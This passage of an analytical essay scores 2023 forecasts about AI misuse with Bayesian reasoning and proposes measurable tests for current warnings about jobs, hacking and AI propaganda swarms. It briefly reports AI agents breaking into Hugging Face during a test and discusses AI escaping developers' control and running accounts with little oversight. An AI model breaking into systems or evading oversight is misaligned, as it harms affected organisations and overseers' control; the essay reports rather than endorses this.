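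Both predictions did well. Even professional fact-checkers often couldn't be certain whether AI was involved. There is also no good evidence that deepfakes changed a national election result by the scoring date.

Two of his other forecasts were less accurate. He thought LLMs of the current design were unlikely to be more persuasive than a skilled human, but by 2026 experiments had found that AI could beat experts in typed debates. He also expected nudity and other banned content to fall to very low levels on the large platforms as their filters improved. He assumed platforms would want to keep such content out, but X's own chatbot posted millions of sexualised images.

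### Three tempting summaries

Three forecasts overstated the harm: that AI lies would flood the 2024 elections, that mass unemployment would arrive within two or three years, and that scams would explode as soon as LLaMA leaked. Warnings about the web were better founded, since AI text did arrive there in huge quantities. "The alarmists were wrong" is therefore too broad a verdict, especially as the people it describes had very different fears.

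The sceptics were complacent about the web too, and by 2026 the same was true of campaign advertising. But they didn't ignore every danger. Narayanan and Kapoor were warning about sexual deepfakes and cloned voices in June 2023. The sceptics were also right to be calm about the 2024 elections. Felix Simon, who co-wrote *Misinformation reloaded?*, expected "at best, modest effects" in *Fears about the impact of Generative AI on misinformation are overblown* (2023), and nobody has measured larger ones.

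"Both were right about different things" is the most accurate of the three, since those who warned of harm were often right about volume, and sceptics were often right about effect. But it gives both sides too much credit. Etzioni and Simon's team made opposing forecasts about the same subject, and Simon's team was closer. On jobs, neither side foresaw that the trouble would show up mainly among workers in their early twenties.

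Some of the best forecasts predicted neither too much harm nor too little. Predictions for the 2024 American campaign in The Information (2024) included at least one high-profile incident involving deepfake audio, but no "AI election apocalypse". Both predictions were right, as the New Hampshire calls became famous that January and no such apocalypse followed.

### How the ranking depends on the rules

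The next table compares only misuse warners and misuse sceptics, because the other camps made too few claims. Each cell shows the camp whose forecasts were closer to what happened.

| What one scores | Elections | Fraud | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, end of 2025 | Sceptics, for images, audio and video | Neither: fraud grew, but AI's share is unknown | Warners |
| Effect, end of 2025 | Sceptics | Sceptics on an immediate surge, otherwise undecided | Sceptics for readers, warners for editors and moderators |
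| Volume, late 2026 | Warners on the use of deepfakes, sceptics on a flood | No annual figures yet | Warners, by a wider margin |
| Effect, late 2026 | Sceptics, on weak evidence | No annual figures yet | Sceptics for readers, warners more clearly for editors and moderators |

At the end of 2025, the sceptics' predictions about effect were clearly more accurate than the warners'. On volume, the two sides were about equally accurate, each more accurate in one area. Judging the predictions in 2026 instead improves the warners' record on both measures, but still doesn't put them ahead on effect.

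Judging a forecast by events after its deadline can also unfairly penalise a forecaster who was right at the time. The British officials gave a 30 per cent chance that hacking would be fully automated by 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Counting that as full automation, despite the deadline, would worsen the score for that forecast from 0.09 to 0.49 and double the officials' average to 0.12.

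Adding other harms would change the ranking more than moving the date would. If sexual deepfakes were included, present-harm critics would gain the most, because some of them named the problem in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor would also gain, but they were prominent misuse sceptics too, so the sceptics' result would depend on which camp got the credit.

The sceptics' lead also depends on elections, where the evidence is weakest. Polls could easily miss it if AI shifted a few close races by a percentage point. The sceptics would still be right that the effects were modest, but the warners would have a good case too, because a shift that small could have changed who won some of those races.

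## How far should this record change trust in today's warnings?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on new evidence, can turn a record of hits and misses into a level of trust. It multiplies the odds that a belief is true by the chance of seeing the evidence if the belief is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the belief is false.

### One miss and one hit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is unsure how far to trust a type of warning, such as "AI will soon flood this or that with fakes". The reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such warnings are reliable, meaning that 70 per cent of them come true, and a 50 per cent chance that they are unreliable, meaning that only 20 per cent do.

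Reliable warnings miss 30 per cent of the time and unreliable ones miss 80 per cent of the time. If the next warning misses, the odds that the warnings are reliable are multiplied by 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375. They fall from 1 to 0.375, which is a 27 per cent chance. If a later warning hits, the odds are multiplied by 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 3.5, and the chance rises to 57 per cent.

| | Chance that such warnings are reliable | Chance that the next one comes true |
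|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 45% |
| After one miss | 27% | 34% |
| After one miss and one hit | 57% | 48% |

The right-hand column matters more to anyone deciding what to do, and it changes much less than the middle one. After one miss and one hit, a reader should trust today's warnings about as much as before.

Not every correct prediction should raise trust this much. Fraud was already growing before ChatGPT, so almost anyone who predicted more of it would have been right. If 95 per cent of reliable forecasters and 90 per cent of unreliable ones would have got it right, a correct prediction raises the chance that a forecaster is reliable only from 50 to 51 per cent. Sceptics who predicted that AI would not bring down a country's voting system should gain just as little trust, since hardly anyone expected that it would.

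### Why four areas are fewer than four tests

If the four misses were independent tests, they would cut the reader's trust from 50 to 2 per cent. They should cut it by less, because elections, jobs, fraud and the web all depended on the same models over the same three years, and many of the forecasts assumed that people would quickly change their behaviour once AI made it cheap to do so. If that assumption was wrong, it could have caused several of the misses.

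Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent tests a set of related ones is worth:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of tests and *ρ* is the average correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated tests to 1 for tests that always agree. With four areas and an invented correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 independent tests. Four misses would then reduce trust to about 17 per cent, a serious loss but still well above 2 per cent. Nobody in 2023 had such a uniform record, and correlated successes should be discounted too. Sceptics were right about the effect of fakes on voters and about misinformation on the web for much the same reason, so they deserve credit for little more than one success.

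The best guide to how far to trust a new warning is the kind of claim it makes, whoever makes it. The 2023 warnings were more accurate about how much AI would produce than about its effects, so a warning that AI will produce a great deal of something deserves more belief than a warning that the public will fall for it. This guide fails for harms that don't depend on fooling the public, such as the sexual deepfakes that pupils made of their classmates.

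### Do the misses count against warnings of extinction?

Some of the people who warned about propaganda also warn that humanity could lose control of AI. Bengio gave both warnings in 2023. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) warns about AI-run propaganda accounts, and its 22 authors include Gary Marcus and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent machines. If someone overrated the danger of propaganda, it is reasonable to wonder about their judgement on loss of control.

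Both the election warnings and the extinction warnings may also reflect a habit of giving too little weight to the ways an argument can fail. Many election warnings predicted what voters would do from what AI could make, and left out the steps between, such as finding an audience. Arguments that AI will cause human extinction also have many steps, and small errors multiply. If an argument has five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are, the conclusion has about a 3 per cent chance. Someone who habitually puts each step at 70 per cent will arrive at about 17 per cent.

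On the other hand, the mechanisms behind the 2023 warnings and today's have little in common. The election forecasts were wrong mainly about what people wanted to read, whom they trusted, and what they were ashamed to do. An AI system that escapes its developers' control can do harm without persuading anyone, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Unlike the near-term warnings, the extinction statement has no deadline. Even if the risk of extinction were 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving three years would be 97 per cent.

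Some direct evidence suggests that people who forecast the near future more accurately are neither more nor less worried about extinction. A 2022 forecasting tournament brought together 169 people, some of them specialists and the others "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records in earlier contests. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risks was close to zero.

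That result is a good reason not to judge extinction warnings by a near-term score, but it isn't conclusive. The 38 questions covered subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI's test scores, and the institute's list of subjects doesn't include fake media or fraud. Participants were also hard to persuade. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives for participants to share their best arguments, brought neither camp materially closer to the other.

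Specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about the long-run threat from AI, and they also forecast its progress more accurately. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had given this an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

The failed predictions about propaganda should slightly reduce trust in extinction warnings, mostly when the same person made both. Someone who had put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent should now put it at about 4.5 per cent if those failures were 10 per cent less likely in a world where the extinction warnings are right. The 10 per cent figure is only a guess.

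### Does faster AI make 2023–25 a poor guide?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months from 2019 to 2025. The horizon grows about threefold a year at the older rate and tenfold at the newer one.

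The estimated speed of this growth looks reliable. When *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3.

It is less clear how far the trend extends beyond software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models on the results. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

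*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's doubling rate, a 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by only about 18 months, or five doublings. Naam's more serious evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, and the gap will widen if that continues.

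Even so, sceptical arguments that relied on AI models being weak have lost support. By 2026, Cunningham's doubt that LLMs could out-persuade a skilled human already looked out of date. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan thought worries about extinction should wait if the danger depended on a further scientific breakthrough, but that argument is less reassuring when AI is improving this fast. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that exam results are poor evidence of usefulness at work has held up better, since Naam's figures show the same kind of gap.

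METR's curve alone doesn't weaken a sceptical case based on distribution or demand. Schroeder and colleagues describe a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Better writing wouldn't have put those posts in front of everyone else.

AI agents might solve the problem of reaching a large audience. The swarms that Schroeder and colleagues fear would maintain thousands of identities for months, join communities, and like one another's posts to make a view seem popular. A documented case of AI accounts gathering a large audience without paying for it would weaken the sceptics' argument far more than any benchmark result could.

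### What better forecasts look like

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In a round that opened on 20 April 2026, it asked how long a software task the best model would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The record then was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters.

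METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The model scored 3 hours and 6 minutes, so progress had almost reached in 18 days what the experts had forecast for eight months.

The experts were wrong, but their forecasts were precise enough for everyone to see that quickly. Their other forecasts on this measure now look slow too. The median expert expected models to manage eight-hour tasks at 80 per cent reliability by 2030. If the length of task that models can manage at that reliability also doubles every 3.6 months, it would have grown from 3.1 hours to eight in about five months.

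Precise questions can still be confusing. Under the panel's strict definition, artificial general intelligence is a system on sale that beats the top tenth of professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. But the question is whether over half the panel will agree that such a system exists, so the answers are forecasts of expert opinion. The comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised its launch report after readers found an error in how it had framed a similar question.

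*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years.

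The experts didn't estimate the overall chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, and it can't be calculated from those figures alone. If there were eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent each, the overall chance would be 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because the risks are probably correlated, which is also the problem with the four areas of 2023. If the risks overlapped completely, the overall chance would equal that of the largest risk, about 22 per cent.

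The panel also put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems that inadvertently spread false information at 12.8 per cent. The record of 2023–25 bears more directly on this risk than on the other four the panel ranked most severe. It suggests that the estimate is too high, because AI text spread across the web without any measurable fall in accuracy.

### Three current warnings

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known current warning about jobs in an interview for Axios's *Behind the Curtain*, published on 28 May 2025. In Axios's summary, AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. A forecast that something "could" happen normally can't be scored, but Amodei also said most workers were unaware "that this is about to happen", so it is fair to hold him to the outer deadline, 28 May 2030.

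One part of the forecast could come true without the other. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations make up less than 6 per cent of the payroll sample described earlier. If half of these workers lost their jobs and stayed unemployed, the American unemployment rate would rise from its June 2026 level of 4.2 per cent to about 7 per cent. Reaching 10 per cent would also require heavy job losses among older or less exposed workers.

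The payroll gap between young workers in more and less exposed jobs is a reasonable measure for the entry-level part. It was 19 per cent in June 2026, after widening by four percentage points in less than a year. At that pace it would be about 36 per cent by the deadline, which is a great deal of harm but still less than half.

Amodei has since changed his emphasis. In May 2026 he stressed that people whose work was 90 per cent automated would do far more of the remaining 10 per cent, and in June he said lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. These later statements shouldn't replace his original forecast when it is scored. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, made a competing forecast with an earlier deadline when he wrote in July 2026 that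 he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

**Hacking.** The Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophe in their category of cyberattacks and weapons by late 2030 at 21 per cent, or 12 per cent with "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions. The category also includes biological weapons and drones, so a test of the hacking warning has to consider cyberattacks separately. One such test is whether a single campaign of cyberattacks causes more than $100 billion in losses by the end of 2030 and investigators find that AI did work the attackers could not have done themselves.

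That last condition is essential because ordinary crime is already enormous. The FTC's highest estimate of what fraud cost American consumers in 2024 was nearly twice the panel's threshold. Measures of what models can do also can't replace measures of damage. PulseAugur's *Frontier models double reliability every 4.7 months, pushing benchmark limits* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. This is a reason to take the warning seriously, but it doesn't show how many attacks succeed against defenders who also have AI.

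Schroeder and colleagues call the ways swarms of AI-run accounts might harm democracy "conditional claims that may materialize", and give no date. The American presidential election on 7 November 2028 would be a sensible first test. By their definition, the accounts in a swarm must keep lasting identities, coordinate, adapt to people's responses, run with little human oversight and be able to work across platforms, so a few thousand repetitive bots would not qualify.

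A test set in advance would do better to measure how many people such a swarm reaches, since its effect on the election result may again be too small to detect. The warning would pass if an independent audit found that at least one in ten American users of a major platform had repeatedly seen posts from such a swarm in the last month of the campaign. The audit would need access to the platform's records, which Schroeder and colleagues want regulators to be able to require.

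| Warning | Measure | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level jobs (Amodei) | Employment at ages 22–25 in more exposed jobs, relative to less exposed ones | 50% lower | 28 May 2030 |
| Mass unemployment (Amodei) | Official US unemployment rate, with evidence that AI caused the rise | 10% | 28 May 2030 |
| Hacking (Saeri and colleagues) | Losses from one campaign that depended on AI | $100 billion | 31 December 2030 |
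| Swarms (Schroeder and colleagues) | Share of a platform's US users who repeatedly saw a swarm's posts | 10% | Election on 7 November 2028, audit within a year |

If AI does little harm in the 2028 election, people may move the warning to 2030 or 2032, as some moved it from 2024 to 2026. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, wrote that AI's impact in 2024 was "far less than originally feared" but that 2026 could be the year its harms fully arrived.

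### When an unlikely harm justifies action

A warning can be worth acting on even if it will probably prove false. Imagine a firm that could lose $25 million to a faked video call, as Arup did. In this example, where every figure except Arup's loss is invented, the firm has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of falling for such a fraud. Requiring staff to ring back on a known number before any large payment would stop four in five of these frauds and cost $20,000 a year in staff time. The rule would prevent an expected loss of $100,000 a year, five times its cost.

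The rule saves 0.005 × 0.8 × $25 million = $100,000 a year on average, five times its cost. Yet in 199 years out of 200 the fraud would not have happened anyway, and someone could fairly call that year's warning a false alarm. The rule stops being worthwhile only when the chance falls below

$$p = \frac{\text{cost of precaution}}{\text{share of harm prevented} \times \text{size of harm}} = \frac{\$20{,}000}{0.8 \times \$25\text{ million}} = 0.1\%$$

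The 2023 record hardly matters for a precaution this cheap. In the earlier example, a miss lowered the chance that the next warning would come true from 45 to 34 per cent, and both figures are hundreds of times higher than 0.1 per cent. The record does matter when a precaution is expensive. If a measure were worth taking only above a 40 per cent chance, that one miss would reverse the decision, and the hit that followed would reverse it again.

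Laws against election deepfakes are one of the more burdensome kinds of precaution because they restrict political speech. Five American states had them in 2023, and 26 did by the time R Street wrote, before the midterms. A federal court struck down California's attempt to ban deceptive deepfakes because it violated the First Amendment. R Street objects to such laws on principle, but it also makes a fair practical point that most are too new for anyone to tell whether they deter people. Requiring a label restricts speech much less than a ban does, so a weaker warning is enough to justify it.

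False alarms also take attention away from other problems. In 2024 legislators and companies put great effort into protecting elections, and some of that effort might have done more good against sexual deepfakes, which were already hurting large numbers of people. Nobody has measured how much attention is lost this way, but ignoring the loss means underestimating the downside of acting on any warning.

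Missing a real harm can do far more damage than heeding a false warning. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. If their experts overstated the chance fivefold, it would still be 2 per cent. A 2 per cent chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $2 billion, enough to justify a good deal of spending on software defences.

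Amodei answers people who accuse him of hype by asking, "Well, what if they're right?" That question is enough to justify cheap measures, such as publishing data on how workers use AI, but not the tax he suggested to Axios, of perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue each time someone pays to use a model. Anyone can ask "what if" about any disaster, so a tax that large also needs an estimate of how likely he is to be right.
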